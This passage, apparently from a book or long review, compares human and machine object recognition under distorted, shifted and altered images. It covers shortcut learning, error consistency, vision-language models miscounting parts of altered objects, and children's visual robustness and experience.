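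Adversarial attacks and distribution shift both expose a network to images unlike its training set. An attacker searches for the change that does the most harm, whereas the images in a test of distribution shift aren't chosen to make the network fail, and its score is its average accuracy on them. A low score is therefore better evidence of how the network will perform in ordinary use than a successful attack is. Comparing the network with people is also simpler, because experimenters can show both the same pictures without having picked them to fool either.

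### Odd poses, new rooms and bad weather

In 2019 three groups measured how networks handle different kinds of shift from their training images. Michael Alcorn and colleagues used a graphics program to place three-dimensional models of objects at random positions and angles. An ImageNet network that recognised the objects in their usual poses mislabelled them in 97% of all poses. Some of those poses, such as a bus seen from directly below, would puzzle a person too. But the network also labelled a bus lying on its side, which people easily recognise, as a "snowplow".

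Andrei Barbu and colleagues built a test set, ObjectNet, from real photographs with varied backgrounds and viewpoints. They paid people to photograph household objects at home, with instructions about which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The instructions were meant to avoid common habits in photography, such as showing a chair upright in a dining room. On the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than they did on ImageNet.

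Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built ImageNet-C by degrading ImageNet's validation photographs while keeping the same objects and scenes. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, each at five strengths. To compare results across kinds of corruption, they divided each network's errors by AlexNet's. ResNets made fewer errors than AlexNet on the corrupted pictures, but mainly because they were better at classifying clean ones. The drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted pictures had hardly changed from AlexNet to the ResNets.

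### The cow and the pasture

In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed that many of these failures have a common cause, which they called shortcut learning. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the standard test but fails when conditions change. The usual example is a network that recognises cows by the pasture around them.

Suppose that a training set contains equal numbers of cows and camels. Of the cows, 95% stand on grass and 5% on sand, and for the camels it is the other way round. A rule that ignores the animal and labels every green picture "cow" is right 95% of the time. A better network would combine the background with the animal. If the animal's shape alone makes "cow" nine times as likely as "camel", and shape and background are independent within each class, the odds for a cow on grass are

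9 × (0.95/0.05) = 171 to 1,

or a probability of 99.4%. For the same cow on a beach they are

9 × (0.05/0.95) = 0.47 to 1,

or a probability of 32%, so the network labels it "camel".

This calculation is sound. If new pictures came from the same source as the training set, an animal of that shape on sand would more likely be a camel. The rule becomes a shortcut only when new pictures come from a different source. People also use the scene as evidence, and can reasonably call a brown blur in a distant field a cow.

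In practice, a network may rely on the background more than this ideal calculation implies. If grass is easier to learn than the shape of a cow, gradient starvation may keep the network from learning the shape well enough to reach odds of nine to one.

A standard test set hides this weakness because its mixture of pictures is similar to the training set's. Suppose a network correctly classifies 99% of cows on grass and 30% of cows on sand. If 95% of the cows are on grass and 5% are on sand, as in the training set, its accuracy on cows is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 96%. If a new test set has half its cows on grass and half on sand, the network's accuracy drops to about 65%, even though its accuracy on each kind of picture is the same.

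### What larger training sets changed

The results from 2019 are no longer a good guide to current networks. In 2021, Alec Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP and compared it with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored 72.3% and the ResNet 32.6%.

*Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision*, which Geirhos and another team published in the same year, compared 52 networks with people on 17 sets of altered pictures, such as sketches and photographs with noise, blur or low contrast. The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the sets, and several of them had been trained on far more photographs than ImageNet contains. The people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds and might have been more accurate with more time.

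These networks may have learned something general, or they may simply have seen similar pictures before. A billion images from the web include plenty of sketches, blurred snapshots and objects on beaches, so a test that was out-of-distribution for an ImageNet network may not be for CLIP. In an experiment that Geirhos's group published in 2018, networks trained on one kind of distortion did better than people on that kind but hardly improved on others. Training on black and white specks, for instance, did not prepare a network for another type of noise that looks much the same to people.

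Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP does well on common test sets because its training data contains similar images. In 2023 they removed the images most like those tests from a large web collection, until the remaining ones were no closer to the tests than ImageNet's photographs are. A version of CLIP trained on the remaining images did worse on some tests but still did well overall, so near-copies of the test pictures can't explain most of CLIP's success. In a 2024 study they removed drawings, paintings and other renditions, leaving only natural photographs. A version of CLIP trained on these photographs lost much of its advantage on renditions.

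The two results are compatible. CLIP apparently doesn't need training on a picture much like the one in the test, but it does need training on pictures in the same style. This is real generalisation, though to images less different from the training set than the headline scores suggested. It also fits the view that people and networks differ mainly in the data they learn from.

### Equal accuracy with different errors

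A person and a network who each label 80% of some blurred photographs correctly may fail on the same photographs or on different ones. Wichmann and Geirhos call agreement on individual images a much stricter requirement for a model of human vision than equal accuracy. The usual measure of it is error consistency, which corrects for chance in the same way as Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

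"Observed" is the share of images on which the two observers are both right or both wrong. "Expected" is the share on which this would happen if their errors were unrelated. For observers with accuracies p and q, it is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Two observers who are each 80% correct should, by chance, both be right on 64% of images and both be wrong on 4%, so their expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375. In a set of 1,000 images, each observer would make 200 errors and they would share 100 of them, compared with the 40 expected by chance. κ would be 1 if they shared all 200 errors and −0.25 if they shared none.

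Two people who look at distorted photographs typically reach a κ of around 0.4, which in a case like this one means they share only about half of their errors. Networks should therefore be compared with 0.4 rather than 1, and the 0.37 that CLIP reached on Wolff and colleagues' blurred pictures looks close to the human level.

Error consistency does not depend on which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person and a network both misclassify a blurred cat, the score is the same whether both answer "dog" or one answers "dog" and the other "oven". A second measure, misclassification agreement, is how often two observers choose the same wrong label on images they both got wrong, corrected for chance in the same way. Suppose they chose the same label on 40 of their 100 shared errors, and both spread their answers evenly over 16 categories. Chance agreement would be 6.25%, so the score is (0.40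 − 0.0625)/(1 − 0.0625), or 0.36.

### A scale of difficulty for people

Researchers can search a network's training set for pictures that resemble a new one, but they have no such record of what a person has seen. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, point out that "out of distribution" therefore has no clear meaning for people, which is a problem when comparing their errors on distorted pictures with a network's. They also object to the way earlier studies combined distortions. The settings for blur and contrast are in different units, so they don't show whether a given blur is as severe as a given loss of contrast. Hendrycks and Dietterich's solution, dividing by AlexNet's errors, makes the scale depend on the peculiarities of one old network.

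Xu and colleagues instead define the shift by how much harder a distortion makes recognition for people. They took the human answers from 14 of the 17 sets in the 2021 comparison, in which people sorted pictures into 16 categories. For each distortion at each strength, they converted each participant's accuracy a into a logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches out the differences near 100%. The score is then

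Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u,

where l_d is the average logit on the distorted pictures, l_u the average on undistorted ones, and s_u the standard deviation between results on undistorted ones. The undistorted average was 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that leaves people 70% correct has a logit of 0.85 and a score of (0.85 − 2.14)/0.28, or about −4.6. One that leaves them 50% correct scores about −7.6.

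Pictures that look nothing alike can fall at about the same point on the scale. At particular settings, a moderately strong blur, a filter that removes everything except fine detail, and a scrambling of local structure were about equally hard. Seven of the 65 distorted conditions did not differ significantly in difficulty from undistorted photographs. These included sketches and photographs turned on their side, either of which would be a large shift for a network trained only on upright photographs. With four participants in each condition, though, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

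The researchers then fitted a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to all the scores, with a penalty for adding clusters. Four clusters fitted best, and the researchers treated them as regimes of difficulty. The table lists all four regimes and gives the order of the model families in the two that the researchers used for ranking.

| Regime | Human performance | Similarity to human errors |
|---|---|---|
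| Reference | As on ordinary photographs, or nearly | Not ranked |
| Near | Moderately lower | Vision-language models and convolutional networks above transformers |
| Far | Much lower, but above chance | Vision-language models and transformers above convolutional networks |
| Extreme | At chance | Left out |

Leaving out the extreme regime matters because people who are only guessing share no errors beyond chance, so there is no human pattern for a network to match. Earlier averages that included such pictures made every network look less human than it was. Of the four regimes, the far one has the least certain results, because few conditions fell into it and their scores varied widely.

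People's errors also changed as the images became harder to classify. In the near regime, pairs of people were about equally consistent on every kind of distortion, and they often chose the same wrong label. Xu and colleagues infer that the picture itself causes these errors, by hiding the right answer and making a particular wrong one plausible. In the far regime, the errors depended more on the person. With very low-contrast pictures, people still largely recognised the same ones, but they gave different wrong answers for the rest. In a separate comparison of which classes people confused with which, difficulty accounted for more of the similarity between conditions than the type of distortion did.

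### Which networks make human errors

Xu and colleagues compared 31 networks with people: 13 convolutional networks, nine that they class as transformers and nine vision-language models. For each condition, they averaged a network's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. If a network averages 0.2 and pairs of people average 0.4, the ratio is 0.5.

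Vision-language models did well on both mildly and severely distorted pictures. Convolutional networks' errors were more human-like than transformers' on mildly distorted pictures and less human-like on severely distorted ones. (The paper's introduction reverses this order at one point, but its statistical tests support the order in the table.) No network came close to the human level overall.

The result for mild distortions is surprising because transformers were often more accurate than convolutional networks on undistorted photographs, yet their errors were not more like people's. Xu and colleagues suggest that a slightly degraded picture still contains both shape and texture, so a network that relies on small patterns can agree with people for different reasons. Alternatively, people may use more texture when a picture is slightly unclear. Heavy blur and noise remove fine detail, and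 the convolutional networks' consistency with people fell almost to zero under these conditions.

Some of that collapse may come from the measure, because error consistency can't be high when two observers differ greatly in accuracy. If a person gets 60% of the pictures right and a network gets 15%, the agreement expected by chance is 43%. Even if the network is right only on pictures that the person gets right, observed agreement is just 55%, and κ is 0.21. The difficulty scale matches conditions for people, not for networks, so a family that loses accuracy faster will tend to lose consistency too, and dividing by the human score doesn't correct for this.

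The families also differ in their training data. All the convolutional networks and most of the transformers learned from ImageNet, while versions of CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images or more. The advantage of vision-language models could therefore come from language, as Xu and colleagues suggest, or from the number and variety of images. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of architecture and training. They also count EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among their nine transformers, though one misclassified model is unlikely to have changed the ranking of the families.

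A scale based on human difficulty also can't measure changes that people hardly notice. A cow on a beach would probably score near zero, because people would still recognise it, and so would an image with the invisible alterations of an adversarial attack. The scale is good for testing whether a network fails the way people do on images that people get wrong. It is less suited to finding images that only the network gets wrong, which matter just as much for deciding whether networks and people have the same categories.

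### Dogs with five legs

Vision-language models answer in words, so they can be tested in another way. The experimenter alters one part of a familiar object so that it differs from what is usual, then asks the model about that part. The picture is sharp and the object is still easy to recognise.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They then asked five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, how many legs each animal had. All five models had identified the subjects and counted their parts perfectly in unaltered pictures, but on the altered ones their average accuracy was 2.5% for mammals and 1.0% for birds. The full benchmark also included logos with an extra stripe, flags with a missing star and altered optical illusions. Across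 the whole benchmark, the models averaged 17% accuracy, and about three quarters of all their answers would have been correct for the normal version.

Those models are now old. ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* claims "industry-leading" scores on the same benchmark for a newer model, but the company is describing its own product, and the questions have been public since 2025.

A newer set of pictures shows a smaller but still large failure. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs, each with a normal picture and a copy that changed the number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears, a car with six wheels or a gecko with one leg. They asked 16 models to choose the right number from four options, with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

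| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People (majority of 25) | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B, the best on altered pictures | not reported separately | 64.6% |

The human scores slightly overstate how well individual people do. Annotators first had to pass a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered, which excluded people who tended to overlook changes such as an extra tail. The scores are also for the majority answer of 25 annotators. If each annotator were right only 70% of the time, and their errors were independent, the majority would still be right on about 98% of pictures. The screening makes an individual accuracy that low unlikely, but the gap between one person and one model is probably somewhat smaller than 48 points. The study may also understate what models can do, because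 those it tested could not reason before answering and stronger ones exist.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, report that GPT-5's score fell from 78.3% to 46.7% on their own altered pictures, which include brain scans as well as everyday objects. Their questions mention the normal fact before asking about the picture, which makes the test harder, so the scores are not comparable with those from CounterCount.

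### Failing to see or leaning on expectation

A model that answers "four" for a five-legged dog may not have registered the fifth leg, or it may have registered the leg but been influenced more by the usual number. The wrong answers show that expectation has some effect. Of the errors that Alzahrani and colleagues recorded on altered pictures, 77% gave the object's normal number. Random errors would have done so only about a third of the time, because the normal number was one of three wrong options.

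But a model that overlooked the leg would also give the normal number. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers varied the question, the picture or the model's internal processing, and measured the effect on accuracy for the altered pictures.

| Change | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|
| "This animal" in place of "this parrot" | almost none |
| Blurring everything except the parts to count | 4.3 |
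| A warning that some pictures are altered | 4.3 |
| Reasoning before the answer (four models) | 3.8 |
| More internal weight on the parts to count (14 models) | 3.3 |

Removing the name made no difference, so the number two comes from the sight of a parrot, not the word. Blurring the rest of the parrot, which makes it harder to recognise but leaves its legs countable, raised accuracy. Vo and colleagues had found a much larger gain of the same kind, 21 points, when they removed the background from their pictures.

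The last row of the table is the most direct evidence that a model can have the information without using it. In these models, a mechanism called attention determines how much each patch of the picture contributes to the answer. In two models the researchers examined, patches showing the counted parts received 35% and 20% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Artificially increasing the weight of these patches corrected some wrong answers without changing the picture. The researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model, so the gain of 3.3 points is an upper estimate.

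All these gains are small compared with the 42-point drop in accuracy between normal and altered pictures. Even with the warning, the models averaged 53.8%. Some of the remaining error is probably due to difficulty with counting. Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more, which expectation alone would not predict. Accuracy on normal pictures showed no such decline, presumably because a model can answer "eight" for a spider without counting. High scores on normal pictures therefore don't prove that the models can count. Unfamiliar objects with the same numbers of parts would measure that ability separately, but CounterCount doesn't include any.

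The models did worse with missing parts than with extra ones, giving the normal number for 64% to 67% of pictures with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with a part added. Both explanations can account for this, since a missing leg leaves nothing in the picture to notice and nothing to contradict the expected number.

Sun and colleagues gave models enlarged crops of the altered part, which should solve the problem if the detail was merely too small to detect. The crops improved the answers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had little effect on several open models or made their answers worse. Reliance on expectation is clearly part of the failure, and in some models it persists even when the altered part fills the image. How much of the remaining failure comes from not detecting the detail probably differs between models.

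People also expect a dog to have four legs. When Keil asked adults what kind of animal the one in his raccoon story was, they gave more weight to what they knew about its origins than to its appearance. The question about the dog concerns only its appearance, so people answer it by looking. The models have general knowledge that an image classifier lacks, but they often rely on it to answer a question that requires looking at the picture.

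## Whether children and networks recognise objects in the same way

Most experiments that compare people with networks use adults, who have been looking at dogs and chairs for decades. Children give some idea of how much of that experience people need. If a four-year-old already recognises objects much as an adult does, the later decades can't explain why adults and networks differ.

The common claim that a network learns as a child does can mean that the two end up recognising the same things and making the same mistakes, that they need the same amount of experience, that they need the same kind of experience, or that experience changes them by the same process. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another. For example, a schoolchild and a pocket calculator both give 56 as the answer to 7 × 8, although only the child learned to multiply.

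### Children's accuracy on distorted pictures

*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022; published in the *Journal of Vision* in 2023) provides the most detailed evidence about outcomes. The researchers tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and the child then pointed to one of 16 icons. To stay interested, the children played a role such as a detective in training, and they could stop after any block of 20 pictures.

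One group of children saw greyscale photographs with up to 35% of the pixels turned black or white. The researchers told them that somebody had spilled salt and pepper on the pictures. Another group saw photographs with smeared contours, which someone had supposedly left out in the rain. A third group saw cue-conflict images.

Accuracy rose with age, most between the 4–6 and 7–9 age groups. But the youngest children were also less accurate on undistorted photographs, and the distortions reduced their accuracy by about the same proportion as adults'. For example, if a child's accuracy fell from 70% to 49% and an adult's from 95% to 66.5%, each would keep 70% of their original score, so they would be equally robust by this measure.

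The youngest children were less accurate than adults on undistorted pictures, largely because of a few categories. They recognised 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but nearly matched adults on aeroplanes and cars. Huber and colleagues infer that children add categories as they grow but do not change how they recognise objects. The samples are small, however. Each experiment had three adults, and the 15 youngest children in the salt-and-pepper experiment averaged 63 pictures each, or about 16 at each level of noise.

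The researchers gave the same pictures to five networks. Two trained on ImageNet did worse on distorted pictures than the 4–6-year-olds. The other three, trained on 14 million to 3.6 billion images, were about as accurate as people or better. On the cue-conflict images, all five differed from people of every age.

| Observer | Training photographs | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 4–6 | – | 88% |
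| Children aged 7–9 | – | 91% |
| Children aged 10–12 | – | 94% |
| Children aged 13–15 | – | 93% |
| Adults | – | 97% |
| VGG-19 | 1.3 million | 8% |
| ResNeXt | 1.3 million | 26% |
| BiT-M | 14 million | 57% |
| SWSL | 940 million | 56% |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 45% |

The figure for SWAG is doubtful, because the preprint also gives it a texture bias of 65%, and the two figures should add up to 100%. The children answered by pointing at icons, and Burgert and colleagues say that very similar icons may draw attention to shape. That could have raised the human scores at every age, though probably not by enough to explain a gap of 30 points or more.

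People of different ages also tended to fail on the same noisy pictures. Their error consistency averaged 0.36, compared with 0.13 between people and networks. The second figure includes the two weak ImageNet networks, whose low accuracy alone would lower it. It is also several years old, and CLIP has since reached 0.37 on blurred pictures.

Children seem to be the "small adults" of Huber and colleagues' title only on some tasks. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* used two-tone images, which are photographs reduced to black and white patches. Adults can usually make sense of such an image once they have seen the original. When researchers asked four- and five-year-olds to find a hat in one, many pointed to a hat-like outline in the wrong place. The children seemed to be matching local outlines instead of grouping the patches into a whole, which is roughly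 how Baker and colleagues described AlexNet and VGG-19. A child can therefore have almost as strong a shape bias as an adult and still make less use of the overall arrangement.

### Outlines shown for a tenth of a second

Even younger children can recognise objects from very little visual information. *Fast and robust visual recognition young children* (Ayzenberg and Lourenco, 2024) tested 128 children aged three to five. Each child saw outlines of objects for 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a masking pattern before and after, and chose between two answers. Some children saw complete outlines, some saw outlines with disturbed contours, and others saw outlines with pieces missing.

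Four- and five-year-olds did better than chance in every condition and at every speed. Three-year-olds did better than chance at every speed when the outlines were complete, but only at 200 milliseconds when the contours were disturbed and only at 250 when pieces were missing. A child who can recognise something in 200 milliseconds should also manage it in 250, so this pattern probably reflects the small number of children in each group more than a real limit on what three-year-olds can recognise.

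The researchers gave the networks some help. For each pair of objects, they trained a simple classifier on a network's features from ordinary photographs, then tested it on the outlines. They tried six kinds of classifier with 5 to 300 training images and counted only the best result. Even so, the networks mostly matched only the youngest children, and only when the outlines were shown at the fastest speeds or had pieces missing. They rarely matched the four- and five-year-olds. Networks generally did better if they had feedback connections or had been trained on repainted pictures.

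The fuller journal paper, *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* (2025), reports that even three-year-olds recognised objects shown for 100 milliseconds. According to Temple University (2025), where Ayzenberg now works, the only networks that outperformed the children had more visual experience than a person could have. As in Huber and colleagues' study, some networks matched children's accuracy, but only when trained on far more pictures than children see.

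### Two meanings of "shape bias"

Developmental psychologists used the term "shape bias" long before anyone applied it to networks. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two- and three-year-olds an unfamiliar object, gave it an invented name, such as "dax", and asked which other objects were daxes. The children tended to choose objects of the same shape, even if the size or material was different.

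This finding concerns which objects a new word covers, whereas the network measure, as Huber and colleagues point out, concerns which cue an observer uses to identify a familiar kind of object. A network could classify every cue-conflict image by shape and still, after seeing one object labelled "dax", give that label to everything of the same colour. Likewise, a child who extends "dax" by shape may recognise her own blanket by its pattern. The children could also see clearly what each object was made of, whereas people often can't identify the textures in cue-conflict images.

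A closer equivalent for a network would be to show it one new object and measure which other objects are nearest to it in the network's feature space. This would test how the network generalises, which matters more for comparing categories than how it chooses between two labels it has already learned.

In children, recognising objects by shape may still be connected to extending names by shape. During their first two years, children begin to recognise objects by overall shape instead of local features. Huber and colleagues cite evidence that this change comes before the bias towards extending names by shape. If so, children can recognise overall shape without the bias, but they may need that ability before they can use shape to extend names.

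### Multimodal models and children's puzzles

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also tested multimodal models on 388 visual puzzles of the kind found in children's workbooks, such as tracing a line through a tangle, finding the shadow that matches an object, and counting the blocks in a pile when some are hidden. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%. No model got more than about a fifth of the block-counting puzzles right.

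Chen and colleagues' results don't support their claim that even three-year-olds can solve such tasks "effortlessly". Gemini did better than the average three-year-old and about 20 points worse than the average six-year-old. The children, 20 at each of four ages and all from one school, took only 20 of the 388 puzzles, so a gap of 20 points is four puzzles. In *KidVis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on ten other kinds of task, where children aged six and seven averaged 95.3 and GPT-5, a model from 2025, averaged 67.3.

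These scores were out of date within months. In July, Kimi (2026) published BabyVision results of 90.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for its own Kimi K3. These results are close to the adult score, but the models could write and run Python programs while solving the puzzles, so the rise since January reflects both better models and better tools. Kimi published the figures while promoting its own model, and researchers from its parent company, Moonshot AI, were on the BabyVision team. On Kimi's in-house test of basic perception, which has no published human score, the same three models scored only about 57% to 60%.

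*ResVision* (2026) offers an explanation for why tools help. A multimodal model turns a picture into a grid of tokens, each a list of numbers for one small patch, and passes them to its language component. The researchers drew strips with 6 to 20 objects spread across ten tokens and asked a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to count them. The model was right at least 93% of the time when there were fewer objects than tokens, 27% of the time when the numbers were equal, and never when there were more objects. Yet a simple classifier trained on the same tokens got every count right.

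The picture's tokens contained information about the number of objects, but the model did not use it in its answer. The simple classifier may not have counted the objects either, because it could have measured how much of the strip they covered. Still, the result fits Firestone's distinction between competence and performance. Enlarging a picture spreads the objects over more tokens, and the model may then answer correctly without having learned anything new.

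High scores on these puzzles support the claim about outcomes, at least for models with tools. They are not evidence for the other claims, because a six-year-old can trace a line through a tangle without writing a program or first learning from much of the text on the internet.

### How many images a child has seen

By the time a child hears the word "cow", she has spent many months looking at animals, people and furniture without labels. A common objection to the analogy between children and networks overlooks this experience. It holds that a child can learn what "cow" means from a few examples, whereas a network needs thousands, but it counts only labelled examples. ImageNet does have about 1,300 labelled photographs for each class, far more than the number of cows a parent points out. It would be fairer to compare the child with a self-supervised network that has already learned from unlabelled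 pictures and then gets a few labelled pictures of cows.

It is also hard to say how many pictures a child has seen. The eyes rest on one point for a fraction of a second, a pause called a fixation, and then jump to another. At three fixations a second for 12 waking hours a day, a child makes

3 × 43,200 × 365.25 × 5 ≈ 237 million

fixations in five years. Huber and colleagues used measured sleep and fixation times and got a similar figure, 254 million by the age of about five. But a child who stares at the same wall for a minute has hardly seen 150 different pictures, so they also made lower estimates.

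For networks, one can count every showing of a picture during training or only the distinct photographs. The table follows Huber and colleagues' suggestion to compare the higher estimates for children with the number of showings, and the lower estimates with the number of distinct photographs.

| What counts as one image for the child | Child of five | Count for networks | ResNeXt | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
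| Every fixation | 254 million | Showings | 115 million | 7.2 billion |
| A new view every second | 85 million | Showings | 115 million | 7.2 billion |
| A new view every eight seconds | 10.6 million | Photographs | 1.3 million | 3.6 billion |
| A new view every minute | 1.7 million | Photographs | 1.3 million | 3.6 billion |

(Huber and colleagues give 4.2 million for the last estimate, because they divided the number of fixations by 60. Dividing the child's waking seconds by 60 gives 1.7 million.)

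By any of these counts, a five-year-old has seen far less than SWAG, from about 28 to more than 2,000 times less. She has seen between three quarters as much and eight times as much as ResNeXt, a broadly similar amount, yet she recognises distorted pictures better than that network does.

BiT-M is the hardest network to reconcile with the view that children need less data. It learned from 14 million photographs and was about as robust as a child of six or seven. If a child takes in one new view every eight seconds, a child of that age has seen roughly the same number. But BiT-M processed each photograph 30 times during training, for a total of 420 million presentations, which is more than the number of fixations the child has made. Whether the child learned from less data than BiT-M therefore depends on whether repeated presentations are counted.

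All these figures count views, but the number of distinct objects may matter more. Huber and colleagues cite head-camera data showing that toddlers see very few objects of any one kind but see those few extremely often. A toddler might look at the same three cups 10,000 times each, while a network trained on ImageNet gets photographs of hundreds of different cups. Nobody knows whether the repetition is a handicap that children overcome or helps them learn. It could help by teaching them which changes in a cup's appearance don't matter.

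Huber and colleagues also suggest that people may create some of their own training data. In imagination and dreams, the brain may recombine stored memories into new examples. If it does, children, like networks, learn from a large collection of images, most of which never reached their eyes. This is speculative, although networks that alternate between real input and self-generated "dreams" become more robust.

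### What evolution may supply

Another objection to these counts is that evolution shaped the human visual system over millions of years, whereas a network starts with random weights. On this view, a child's few years of visual experience are like a final round of training, and a fair count would include the experience of all her ancestors.

Evolution may explain part of children's robustness. Animals that could recognise food and predators in fog or at dusk had an advantage, and Huber and colleagues argue that people can't see enough while growing up to become robust in the way that networks with very large training sets do. Natural selection would therefore have favoured visual systems that learn from limited experience. But evolution can't have supplied the categories themselves, because cars and aeroplanes, which our ancestors never saw, were among the categories on which the youngest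 children came closest to adults. Children must inherit something more general, such as a tendency to treat objects as solid things that keep their shape when they move.

Brain scans suggest that some visual organisation appears very early in life. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* examined a region on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognise objects. Henry reports in *Babies can categorise objects from as young as two months old* that researchers scanned 130 two-month-olds while they looked at pictures from 12 categories, such as animals and trees. The researchers could predict from a baby's brain activity which category the baby was looking at.

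This doesn't prove that the categories are innate. A baby who is awake for 11.5 hours a day has had about 2.5 million waking seconds by two months, enough for several million fixations. It also doesn't show that the babies know what a tree is, since pictures of trees may produce similar brain activity simply because they look alike. The paper also notes that even an untrained network can respond differently to different objects because of its architecture. Engineers chose that architecture after years of trial and error, so networks also inherit something, though much less than children do.

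Counting evolution as learning weakens the claim that people need less data overall than networks. But a child still learns differently from a network that starts with random weights, because the child begins with useful expectations about objects.

### Differences in the kind of experience

A child's experience also differs in kind from a collection of photographs. She sees a cup continuously, and her view changes as she moves. She also feels the cup and its weight, usually while someone is talking. Huber and colleagues consider this a possible reason for children's robustness, but acknowledge that they did not vary the quality of the training data to test it. They cite a 2019 simulation by Robert Jacobs and Chenliang Xu in which networks trained on both vision and touch were less affected by changes in viewpoint than networks trained on vision alone. The simulation is one of the few direct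 tests of whether handling things changes how a learner sees them, though it did not involve children.

Children also influence what they see. Toddlers look longer at objects they are holding, and often turn them around. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* trained networks on reconstructions of what toddlers had at the centre of their gaze during 12 minutes of play. These networks learned to recognise individual objects from different angles significantly better than networks trained on adults' views. Training on longer head-camera recordings is the main way to find out how much the kind of experience matters.

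### Brain responses and the process of learning

It is much harder to find out whether experience changes children and networks by the same process. One approach is to compare networks with brain activity at different ages. For *Vision Models Capture Complementary Representations in Children That Converge in Adults*, Bersch, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 16 eight-year-olds, 11 twelve-year-olds and 20 adults. Everyone saw the same 48 pictures of faces, toys, scenes and body parts.

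Brain signals and network features are in different units, so the researchers compared patterns of similarity. For each of the 1,128 possible pairs of the 48 pictures, they measured how much the brain's responses to the two pictures differed and how much a network's features differed. The two lists of differences correlate if pairs that produce similar brain responses also produce similar network features.

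CLIP's list already correlated with that of the eight-year-olds. Networks trained on pictures without captions matched the brain responses more strongly later in development, and clearly matched them in adults. To isolate what was specific to CLIP, Bersch and colleagues removed everything its list shared with that of a vision transformer of the same design. The remainder still had a correlation of 0.12 with the eight-year-olds' responses.

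They then compared a version of CLIP with a self-supervised network that had the same architecture and trained on the same 15 million pictures for the same length of time. CLIP again accounted for something in the children's responses that the other network did not. CLIP's training on captions may explain this, but the networks' training tasks also differed in other ways, and the researchers don't claim to have isolated the effect of language.

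Much of the match between CLIP and the brain responses came from broad distinctions, such as whether something is living or non-living. These distinctions became about twice as strong in the brain responses between childhood and adulthood, while the responses' match with brightness and pixel values stayed weak at every age. Children's recordings are usually noisier than adults', which could explain some of the increase.

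The result is suggestive but small. A correlation of 0.12 corresponds to 1% to 2% of the variation, although noise limits how high such a figure can go. Only 11 twelve-year-olds took part, and the moment-by-moment tests of the match did not correct for the number of moments tested. Eight-year-olds have also been talking for years, so a resemblance to CLIP at that age can't show that language helped them learn to see objects.

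The main limitation is that Bersch and colleagues compared children only with fully trained networks. They can tell which trained network most resembles an eight-year-old's brain responses, but not whether any network goes through a similar stage during training. Researchers could test this by saving copies of a network throughout training and testing each copy on tasks that younger and older children perform differently. If experience changes children and networks in similar ways, the network should at some point switch from relying on local features to relying on overall shape, as children seem to do before they are two.

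## Networks trained on what children see

If networks and people classify images differently because their experience differs, a network with more childlike experience should classify images more like a person does. Some researchers test this by training networks on video from cameras worn by young children. Others train networks on ordinary photographs degraded to match an infant's eyesight. A third approach is to raise newborn chicks in chambers where researchers control everything the chicks see, and then train a network on the same views.

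Success in such an experiment is easier to interpret than failure. If a network learns a task from a child's recordings, the recordings must contain enough information to learn it, although the child may have learned it differently. If the network fails, it may be a poor learner, or the recordings may lack something the child had, such as touch, the ability to act on things, or the choice of where to look.

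### Words from one child's recordings

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a head camera that a boy called Sam wore on and off between the ages of 6 and 25 months. That is less than 1% of his waking hours over that period, assuming he was awake for 12 hours a day. Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words* reports that the data contained more than 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from people nearby.

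The network has the same two-part design as CLIP. For each frame, it gives a probability to every utterance in the batch. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss, with the utterance spoken at that moment in place of a label.

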